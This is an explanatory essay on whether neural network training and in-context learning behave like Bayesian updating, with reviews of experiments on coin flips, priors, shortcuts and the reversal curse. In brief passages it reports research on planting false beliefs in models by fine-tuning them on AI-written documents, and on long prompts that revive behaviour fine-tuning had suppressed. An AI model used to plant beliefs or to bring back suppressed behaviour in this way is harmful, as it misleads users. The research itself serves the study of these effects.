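Gradient descent doesn't look much like Bayes' rule, because it adjusts a network's weights without listing hypotheses or multiplying a prior by a likelihood. It may still treat training data as a Bayesian treats evidence, which is a separate question from how the trained network updates on a prompt. The main argument that gradient descent does treat data this way starts with a training method that is far too slow to be practical.

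### Training by guesswork

Guess & Check repeatedly draws a network's weights at random until the network gets every training example right. This procedure is exactly Bayesian. Its hypotheses are the functions the network can compute, each of which gives an answer for every possible input. The prior probability of a function is the share of random draws that produce it. Guess & Check conditionalizes on the training data by discarding the functions that disagree with it and keeping the rest in their original proportions.

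Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent finds each function about as often as Guess & Check would. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual version of gradient descent and uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In their main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They treated trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 further images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions, and counted how often each function came up.

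Guess & Check would have taken far too long to run, so the researchers estimated its results by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, which matches the Bayesian answer exactly for an infinitely wide network.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of gradient descent's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network, with film reviews and pictures of clothing, and with several variants of gradient descent.

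They explain this by volume. If one function occupies a vastly larger region of the space of possible weights than another, random draws will produce it more often, and gradient descent from a random starting point will probably reach it more often too. The explanation works only if the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, those differences shrank and the agreement mostly disappeared. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of gradient descent's. Gradient descent found almost everything the Bayesian method favoured, but also many functions to which the Bayesian method gave little probability. On average, gradient descent misclassified 13.4% of the test images, and the Bayesian method 5.8%. This is a serious limitation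 because weighing evidence well matters most when data are noisy.

The training settings also made a difference. In one set of runs, increasing the batch size from 32 examples to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on how many examples are processed at a time.

### How much does gradient descent add?

If Guess & Check generalises as well as gradient descent, the architecture explains most of a network's success and the training method little. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, and tests of it have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that random networks that fit up to 32 training examples did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues, using much more data and a different way of estimating volumes, found that typical well-fitting networks often did as well as those trained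 by gradient descent, or better.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which let them estimate how many of the possible networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%.

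| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent, all images at each step | Gradient descent, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the data grow. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but the random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio fell only in the comparison with small-batch gradient descent, from 1.6 to 1.4. So the table supports their reconciliation less firmly than the shrinking gaps suggest, and none of its results come from networks with ordinary weights.

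Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. It proves that Guess & Check generalises better as the model gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent.

Some versions of gradient descent are closer to Bayesian sampling than others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers training with a constant step size. The weights approach an optimum and then bounce around it, and with suitable settings, the values they take approximate a posterior. Adding the right kind of random noise at each step gives an exact Bayesian sampler in principle. But Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note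 that this sampler would have to run for an unrealistically long time. They consider it "likely false for real-world neural networks" that training samples from the posterior. They defend the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a given region of low loss is roughly proportional to the region's volume.

That weaker claim seems reasonable for networks trained on plenty of clean data. Nobody has made the function-by-function comparison for a large language model, which is typically trained on most of its data only once or a few times and never fits it perfectly.

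### A prior nobody chose

If training is even roughly Bayesian, the network's prior matters a great deal. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this prior for networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed.

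Complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones, since each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. A learner that favored no function over another would therefore almost always pick a complex one, and in simulations such a learner did no better than chance on new inputs. In a standard network with random weights, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a function's probability. This cancels the effect of the greater number of complex functions, so the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

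Unlike most earlier work on this bias, the experiment changed the prior. For one type of network, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simplicity. With the widest distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that training usually found one of them. Networks with this prior were much worse at learning simple functions than networks with a stronger preference for simplicity, and both did badly on very complex functions. The researchers could also predict the complexity of the functions that training found by multiplying the measured prior by a likelihood.

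Developers usually set the spread of a network's initial weights to keep training stable, not to express a belief about the world. But the spread helps determine which of the functions that fit the data the network will learn. Other design choices have the same effect. In the 2020 study, adding a standard component called max-pooling to an image network made the most accurate function found more probable under both gradient descent and the Bayesian calculation.

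*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that a preference for simplicity needs further defence. Classical learning theory has theorems that link simplicity to success on new data, but they concern the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. If the class is limited enough, training error is a good guide to future error for every function in it. Modern networks can express so many functions that these guarantees become useless. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds, but the paper argues that no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to accuracy.

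*Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that, since nothing strictly justifies the network's prior, researchers should try to find out what it assumes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small amounts to a strong preference for short programs. But it notes that a suitably chosen programming language can make any finite data look simple, so what counts as simple depends on the choice of language.

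### Shortcuts

Suppose every cow in a set of training photos stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network could classify the photos by the animal's shape or by the colour of the background. Both rules fit every photo, so their likelihoods are equal and the photos don't change the odds between them. If the background rule is 20 bits simpler, and each extra bit of complexity halves a rule's prior, the odds in its favour are about a million to one, however many of these photos the network trains on. The network will then classify a cow on a beach as a camel because of the sand.

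Researchers call such rules shortcuts. An exact Bayesian with the same prior would make the same mistake, so making training more Bayesian wouldn't help, but more varied data would. If the Bayesian assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, each photo of a cow on sand multiplies the odds on the shape rule by 99, and four such photos are enough to make that rule the more probable one.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes changing the prior instead. It argues that problems which took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a learner should distrust any it finds. The paper uses a very small network to detect shortcuts. If that network can solve a supposedly hard task, the data probably contain a shortcut. Testing on held-out photos from the same collection wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the cows in those photos stand on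 grass too.

### The order of the evidence

Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for a coin's chance of heads. After each flip, it moves the estimate halfway towards the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. This is gradient descent on squared error with a fixed step size. The table compares this learner with a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias.

| Results | Halfway rule, after each flip | Bayesian forecast, after each flip |
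|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.88, 0.44, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.13, 0.56, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 |

The Bayesian ends at 0.5 both times because only the counts matter. The halfway rule gives the latest flip half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Ten flips later, a result's weight has fallen to about 0.05%.

The learner differs from the Bayesian because its step is fixed. If it moved a third of the way on the first flip, a quarter on the second, a fifth on the third and a sixth on the fourth, its estimates would match the Bayesian's exactly. A fixed step is right for some problems. If the quantity being estimated drifts at random, older observations are less informative, and with a certain amount of drift and bell-shaped noise, a Bayesian would eventually use the halfway rule. But developers generally shuffle pretraining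 data, so a document's position is unrelated to how current or reliable it is.

Large networks have a related problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material can erase what they learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving 1 and then on sums involving 2, and it quickly lost its ability to do the first set. A Bayesian who had seen both sets would hold the same beliefs whichever came first. Shuffling the training examples spreads the forgetting thinly over the whole run, but fine-tuning brings the problem back because all the new examples arrive last. Developers still often mix older data into later training to reduce forgetting.

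One remedy is based on Bayes' rule. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated the posterior from the first task and used it as the prior for the second, by penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most for the first task. This correction helps, which suggests that ordinary gradient descent doesn't carry earlier evidence forward as a Bayesian would.

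### What a network infers from its training documents

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed the film. Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often can't do this. After fine-tuning on invented facts like this one, each stated in only one order, the models couldn't answer questions that reversed the order. GPT-4 was also much more reliable at naming a real celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent.

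The finding still holds for standard training, at least in small models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested models on four sets of artificial facts. The training data included many facts in both directions, so the models could have learned that the relations were reversible. After standard next-word training, they scored close to 0% on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one direction.

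Training the model on a version of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, raised accuracy on the reversed questions to 45% for the fictional celebrities and 17% for a set of nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asked for. So the models learned to produce the name from the film only if they had been trained to do something similar. The networks seemed to store the two directions separately, and a linear probe found no common operation that turned one into the other.

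*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" doesn't always imply "B is A". For example, "a cat is a mammal" doesn't imply that a mammal is a cat. Also, common facts tend to appear in large training sets in both directions, which would hide the problem in everyday use. But for a fact like the film's director, failing to answer the reversed question plainly violates coherence. The failure is specific to knowledge stored in the weights, because models can usually answer the reversed question when the original fact is in their prompt.

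Other experiments show networks drawing conclusions that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris without written reasoning or examples in its prompt. Another model, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts. These models are now old, so the failure rates may be out of date, but the successes still show that gradient descent can combine scattered evidence about a hidden cause.

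Gradient descent can also take account of where a claim comes from. A Bayesian should update more on a reliable source. If a source is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, its word multiplies the odds on a claim by 9, whereas the word of a source that is right half the time changes nothing. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements marked with one of two arbitrary tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the rest of the training data, and those with the second did not. When the models later trained on new statements, they absorbed more from those with the first tag. Bayes' rule requires an effect in this direction, but the experiment didn't test whether its size was right.

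Developers can use this kind of learning to plant beliefs. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on many AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true. They then tested whether the models used the claim in related reasoning, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the same way as things they already knew. Fine-tuning often passed all three tests, while stating the claim in a prompt did not. Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Those beliefs stayed fragile, and the models represented them differently from what they already knew.

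A Bayesian would also resist a claim with a very low prior, but she would notice if many documents had the same origin. Ten independent reports that each double the odds on a claim together multiply them by 1,024, while ten copies of one report only double them. Gradient descent has no step that checks for copies. A network may learn to discount some kinds of text, as the tagged statements suggest, but the planted beliefs show that thousands of documents from one source can override what a model would otherwise say.

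### One network is a single guess

Even if training sampled perfectly from a Bayesian posterior, it would leave out much of what people want from a Bayesian reasoner. In the 2020 study, a posterior closely matched the combined results of a million training runs, but each run produced only one function, and developers normally deploy the result of one run.

Anna's coins show how much this reduces accuracy. After three heads, her credence that the coin is biased is 0.80. If she instead picks one hypothesis at random, choosing "biased" with probability 0.80, and treats it as certain, her expected Brier penalty doubles from 0.158 to 0.315. That is worse than the 0.25 she would get by ignoring the flips and saying 0.5. A network gives probabilities for its answers, and training with log loss can make them match the frequencies in its training data. But those probabilities don't necessarily reflect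 how many other functions would fit the same data and give different answers.

Error bounds have the same problem. Anna's total log loss is at most 0.69 nats higher than that of the better of her two hypotheses. In general, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would produce a network almost identical to Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a chance of 1 in 10^360,000,000. The total log loss of a mixture over all possible weights would therefore exceed the average for such networks by at most about 830 million nats, which is less than 0.003 nats per symbol over 300 billion symbols of text.

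The bound applies to the mixture, though, which nobody can compute, and not to the single network that gradient descent returns. Even for the mixture, the bound limits only the total. Giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens adds about 14 nats to that total, so 830 million nats would allow some 60 million such mistakes.

A developer could recover some of the spread that a single network lacks by training many networks from different random weights and having the system ask a person for help whenever they disagree. This works only if the training runs produce different functions, but in the digit experiment a few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ accounted for most of the results. If the background rule has prior odds of a million to one over the shape rule, a hundred networks sampled from the posterior will almost certainly all have learned the background rule.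 They will all label the cow on the beach a camel, so the system won't ask for help.

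## Do language models learn from examples in the prompt as a Bayesian would?

Small networks trained on artificial data can learn from a prompt almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but researchers chose the prior for those networks. They don't choose one for a model trained on ordinary text, so they have to test the model by its outputs. They give it a sequence such as "heads, heads, heads", read off the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and compare those probabilities with a Bayesian's forecast.

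### Inferring a hidden concept

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave the best-known reason to expect language models to learn from prompt examples as a Bayesian would in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assume that each training document begins with a hidden concept drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which generates the text. A model that has perfectly learned this process predicts the next token with the posterior predictive distribution, where the concepts correspond to the two coins in Anna's example.

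Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Turkey:". Both examples fit "capital city" and "largest city" equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two concepts, and the model should split its prediction between Ankara and Istanbul. Adding "Brazil: Brasília" should shift nearly all of the prediction to Ankara. If that line has probability 0.99 under "capital city" and 0.01 under "largest city", it multiplies the odds on "capital city" by 99.

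Prompts like this string together separate examples that wouldn't appear in a row in a normal document, so the joins between examples can push the posterior in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, as long as the examples carry more evidence for the right concept than the joins can carry against it. If each example multiplies the odds on the right concept by 3 and each join at most halves them, the odds still grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per example.

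Experiments with small models trained on artificial text supported the theory. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the theory isn't a theorem about arbitrary prompts. Real text doesn't come from a hidden Markov model, and no real model has learned its training distribution perfectly.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A more direct test uses the order of the data. Anyone who thinks a coin has a fixed but unknown bias should treat its flips as exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence of flips doesn't change its probability. With a uniform prior over the bias, "heads, heads, tails" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "tails, heads, heads" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

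Bruno de Finetti proved the converse. If a forecaster's probabilities for an endless sequence are exchangeable, meaning they never depend on the order of the observations, they match those of a Bayesian who has a prior over possible sources and treats the observations as independent draws from one of them. A tester who finds exchangeable forecasts therefore knows that a suitable prior exists and doesn't need to find one inside the model. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that the theorem needs exchangeability at every length. For example, if someone draws both balls from an urn with one red and one white ball, "red, white" is as likely as "white, red", so the two draws are exchangeable. But they always differ in color, and no mixture of independent draws can rule out both "red, red" and "white, white".

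Nobody can check every ordering of a long sequence, so researchers often test a weaker consequence, the martingale property. Like Anna's credence in the biased coin, the forecast for the next flip must stay the same on average when the forecaster imagines a flip and conditions on it. With a uniform prior and three heads seen, the forecast is 4/5. An imagined fourth head would raise it to 5/6 and an imagined tail would lower it to 4/6. The forecaster expects these with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, so the average is

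(4/5)(5/6) + (1/5)(4/6) = 24/30 = 4/5

If the average came out higher, the forecaster would have become more confident in heads without learning anything about the coin.

Failing the martingale test can count against the hypothesis that a forecaster is Bayesian about coin flips, but passing doesn't prove it. The halfway rule passes, because from an estimate p it moves to (p + 1)/2 with probability p and to p/2 otherwise, which averages to p. But starting from 0.5, it gives "heads, heads, tails" a probability of 0.047 and "tails, heads, heads" a probability of 0.078, so its forecasts aren't exchangeable.

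### The martingale test on real models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its motivating example is a drug trial with results for only half its patients. A company might ask a model to generate the missing results, then use them to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model's predictions drift as it generates more results, the decision may depend on how many it generated.

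The prompts contained flips of coins with three different biases, draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean, or records of which patients had a fever and a fictional disease. The instructions for the coins and the bell curve stated that the draws were independent and came from the same distribution. The model then continued the sequence, typically 200 times for each set-up.

Falck and colleagues calculated two statistics from these continuations. One is the average value in the first half of a continuation minus the average in the second half, which should be close to zero if the forecasts don't drift. The other compares how often a head comes immediately after a head with how often one comes several flips later, and these rates should be about equal if the flips are exchangeable. Even a perfect Bayesian's continuations would give slightly different values by chance, so they simulated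 such a Bayesian and checked whether each model's statistics fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulations.

| Data | Seen, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 on two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 50, then 100 | More frequent departures |
| Coin flips (Llama 2 and Mistral only) | 100, then 1,000 | More severe departures, with a steady drift towards one outcome |
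| Bell curve with mean −1 | 100, then 50 | Clear departures by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the Bayesian range on the patient records. GPT-3.5 also only partly succeeded on the bell curve. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian's predictions must have a variance above 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to it, but GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.71.

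For a third statistic, uncertainty, the researchers estimated the coin's bias from the generated flips alone in each continuation and measured the spread of these estimates. The more real flips a Bayesian has seen, the more alike its continuations will be. The halfway rule would fail this check, because its continuations soon become nearly all heads or nearly all tails, however many real flips came before. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

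Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They did rule out an exact version of it. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain the failures, because most reasonable priors lead to almost the same predictions after 50 flips. But most of the models passed the coin tests when the continuations were short, and the researchers expected long continuations to magnify small errors. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100.

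Their further claim, that a model that fails follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning, is too strong. Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities gives a probability for every possible sequence, and its forecast after three heads is the one obtained by conditionalizing that distribution on three heads. A model that reads and writes one token at a time can't avoid conditionalizing in this sense. The failures show that its distribution differs from that of someone who believes the prompt's description of the data. A good Bayesian who suspected that a typed list of coin flips was partly made up might also fail the test.

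### What order effects cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability, but argue that researchers should measure how much this reduces accuracy. They measure this by how much a model's expected log loss exceeds a Bayesian forecaster's.

They prove that the average excess over different orderings equals the excess that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over the orderings, plus the amount added by using a single ordering. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.80, and a model forecasts 0.75 when it reads the flips in one order and 0.85 in another. The model's average forecast equals the Bayesian one, so the whole excess comes from the order, and it averages only 0.008 nats. A model can therefore visibly fail an exchangeability test even when its average excess is very small.

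Chlon and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits per flip for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. Both models forecast well, but a Bayesian has little left to learn about a coin after 256 flips. By a standard approximation, a Bayesian would have an excess of 0.020 bits after using only about 30 of the flips and 0.011 bits after using about 50, so the models failed to use most of the evidence.

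Averaging over orderings reduced the excess to 0.002 and 0.001 bits, which is the basis for "in expectation" in the paper's title. But averaging makes any method that gives too much weight to recent data look better than it is. The halfway rule's forecast depends mostly on the last two or three flips, but averaging its forecasts over every ordering of 256 flips gives almost exactly the share of heads. The results for single orderings are therefore more informative. They are also closer to ordinary use, since people normally give a model their examples in one order.

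The researchers also asked whether the forecasts were closer to maximum likelihood, a non-Bayesian method that sets the probability of heads to the share of heads so far. If the first three flips are heads, maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 1 on the next flip, while the paper's Bayesian reference, whose prior slightly favours extreme biases, gives 0.875. After four flips, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to maximum likelihood. By 256 flips, the two references were almost identical and the difference had vanished.

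This comparison shows that the models hedge after a short run of data. But maximum likelihood is a weak baseline, because it assigns zero probability to any outcome absent from the data. Many non-Bayesian rules that hedge would also beat it, including one that discounts older flips and adds a little uncertainty. The paper also compares the models with the rule (r + 1)/(n + 2) and finds only small differences with no consistent sign. That rule gives the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior, so the comparison can't distinguish Bayesian forecasts from others.

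Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's place in the sequence. They restarted the position numbers within each example in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, without changing the weights or the text. On a Bayesian prediction task, this reduced the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 but slightly raised the loss. On a control task in which the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. The mechanism that makes the model inconsistent about coin flips is therefore useful when order matters, as it does in most text.

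They also trained small transformers from scratch. Those without positional encoding gave the same forecast for every ordering, to within rounding error, but the researchers had designed these networks to ignore order unless they received positions. The experiment on the pretrained model is better evidence because its design did not guarantee the result.

In another experiment, they decoded the number of heads from the model's activations. They then copied the part of the activations that carried the count from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. This restored about 85–88% of the difference between the two forecasts, while copying randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. The model apparently uses a running count to predict the next flip, but so would many non-Bayesian forecasters, including one who uses maximum likelihood.

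The order of material in the prompt affects log loss more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered Qwen's log loss by only 0.002 nats. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging over their order lowered log loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The two papers largely address different questions. Chlon and colleagues scored forecasts made from real data, while Falck and colleagues let the models condition on their own output, where a slight bias can compound. A model may therefore be adequate for forecasting the next patient's result, but drift is a concern if it has to generate data for the other fifty.

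### How models weigh each coin flip

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) examined priors and updates separately. They tested small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Phi-2. To measure the priors, they gave each model 50 wordings of a sentence like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", and found that every model favoured heads.

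Telling the models about the coin's bias didn't help much. A Bayesian who trusted the prompt would adopt the percentage of heads it stated. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% regardless of the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

Examples worked better than descriptions. Three coin flips in the prompt were enough to improve the forecasts considerably, but even a hundred didn't make them fully accurate. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

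Their own measurements cast some doubt on this. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. They then fitted a modified form of Bayes' rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a discount factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 gives ordinary updating for a fixed coin. The table shows the fitted factors for the three models they tested both with and without instruction tuning. The number in brackets is how many flips it would take to estimate a fixed coin's bias equally precisely from the plain share of heads.

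| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (16 flips) | 0.47 (3 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (3 flips) | 0.31 (2 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (5 flips) | 0.91 (21 flips) |

Some discounting was reasonable here because the coin did change, but it changed only once in a hundred flips, so a memory of two or three flips is far too short. In the long run, a discount factor of 0.5 is equivalent to the halfway rule, so two of these six models were updating in almost exactly that way. Discounting would also explain why a hundred flips weren't enough. The effect of a poor prior shrinks as flips accumulate, but a forecaster with a discount factor of 0.88 watching a coin with a 20% chance of heads will keep fluctuating by about 0.1 around the right forecast indefinitely.

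Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning shortens a model's memory of earlier examples, and it did in two of the three pairs of models. Falck and colleagues had similarly found that the two instruction-tuned models in their study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. This pattern would make sense, because pretraining uses log loss and instruction tuning usually rewards something else. But the evidence is thin, and the Mistral pair showed the opposite effect.

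Language models also favour recent data in tasks other than coin flips. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Jannik Kossen and colleagues studied how models such as Llama 2 use labelled examples in a prompt. The models could learn new relationships between inputs and labels, but examples closer to the question had more influence. They also struggled to fully overcome preferences from pretraining, even when many examples contradicted them. A Bayesian with a strong enough prior could have such stubborn preferences, but she wouldn't weigh interchangeable examples by their position.

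### Learning curves

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Aryaman Arora and colleagues, 2024) tests the Bayesian account on the whole curve of improvement as a prompt gets longer. It starts from a model with a prior over several tasks and derives how the probability of the next example should rise with the number of examples already seen. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced a model's prior for some unwanted behaviour to one in a thousand, and each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under that behaviour as under the model's usual behaviour. Three examples then multiply the odds by 1,000 and make the two behaviours about equally likely. The theory explains why a long enough prompt can bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed, and the paper reports that its formula predicted when this would happen.

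The formula matched the accuracy of earlier curves with no Bayesian basis, so its fit alone gives little reason to prefer the Bayesian explanation. The formula also includes an adjustable term for how efficiently the model learns from each example. This term works like the learning rate in tempered updating, so the formula can accurately describe even a model that systematically learns too slowly.

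### Tests from 2026

More recent studies have repeated these tests on somewhat newer or larger open models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights a hundred coin flips, one per conversation turn. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and compared its probability of heads with that of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

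The larger models' overshooting may partly reflect the wording of the question. All the models were instruction-tuned, and the prompt asked them to predict the next flip by choosing between two options. As with answers marked simply right or wrong, a model choosing the option most likely to be correct will give that option a probability well above its true chance. The format also affected smaller models, which sometimes gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips in a single message.

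In a second task, the models read film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and the researchers asked for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. A Bayesian would use its beliefs about the user's type to predict the rating, by averaging over the types. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings.

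In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in a row, keeping all earlier answers in the prompt. In a detailed example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Since the model's own answers contain no new information about the question, the early drift violates the martingale property. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the property but doesn't prove that it holds.

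The settled probabilities also weren't necessarily better than the original ones. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but its settled probabilities favoured the right answer only 50% of the time. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78%. Compared with asking once, this lowered the log loss from 3.04 to 0.88 nats but raised the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.43, so the more stable forecasts were better by one proper scoring rule and worse by the other.

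## Do the probabilities language models state change as Bayes' rule requires?

The coin-flip tests mostly read a model's forecast from the probability it gives to the next token. Researchers can also ask a model directly how likely something is, show it evidence and ask again. These answers are called elicited credences. The method works for questions with no sequence to continue, such as whether a patient has a disease, but researchers need a standard for what the second answer should have been.

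### Two ways to check an answer

Researchers compare the probability a model states after seeing evidence with the posterior given by Bayes' rule. They calculate that posterior either from a known prior and known likelihoods or from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The second method tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose two models answer questions about Anna's drawer, and both start with credence 0.5 that the coin is biased. The correct posterior after three heads is 0.80.

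| | Stated chance of three heads, biased coin | Stated chance of three heads, fair coin | Posterior these answers imply | Stated posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Model A is self-consistent, but its posterior is wrong because its likelihoods are wrong. Model B's posterior is right but doesn't follow from its own likelihoods. For most real questions, nobody knows the correct likelihoods, so self-consistency is the only available test, and it can't detect Model A's mistake.

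### Probabilities that don't fit together

Before testing how a model's credences change, one can check whether they are coherent at one time. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this in an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, using equations that any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. For example, the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind must equal the probability of rain. The models' answers often broke such equations, in much the same ways as people's do. When the researchers repeated a question, the models' answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

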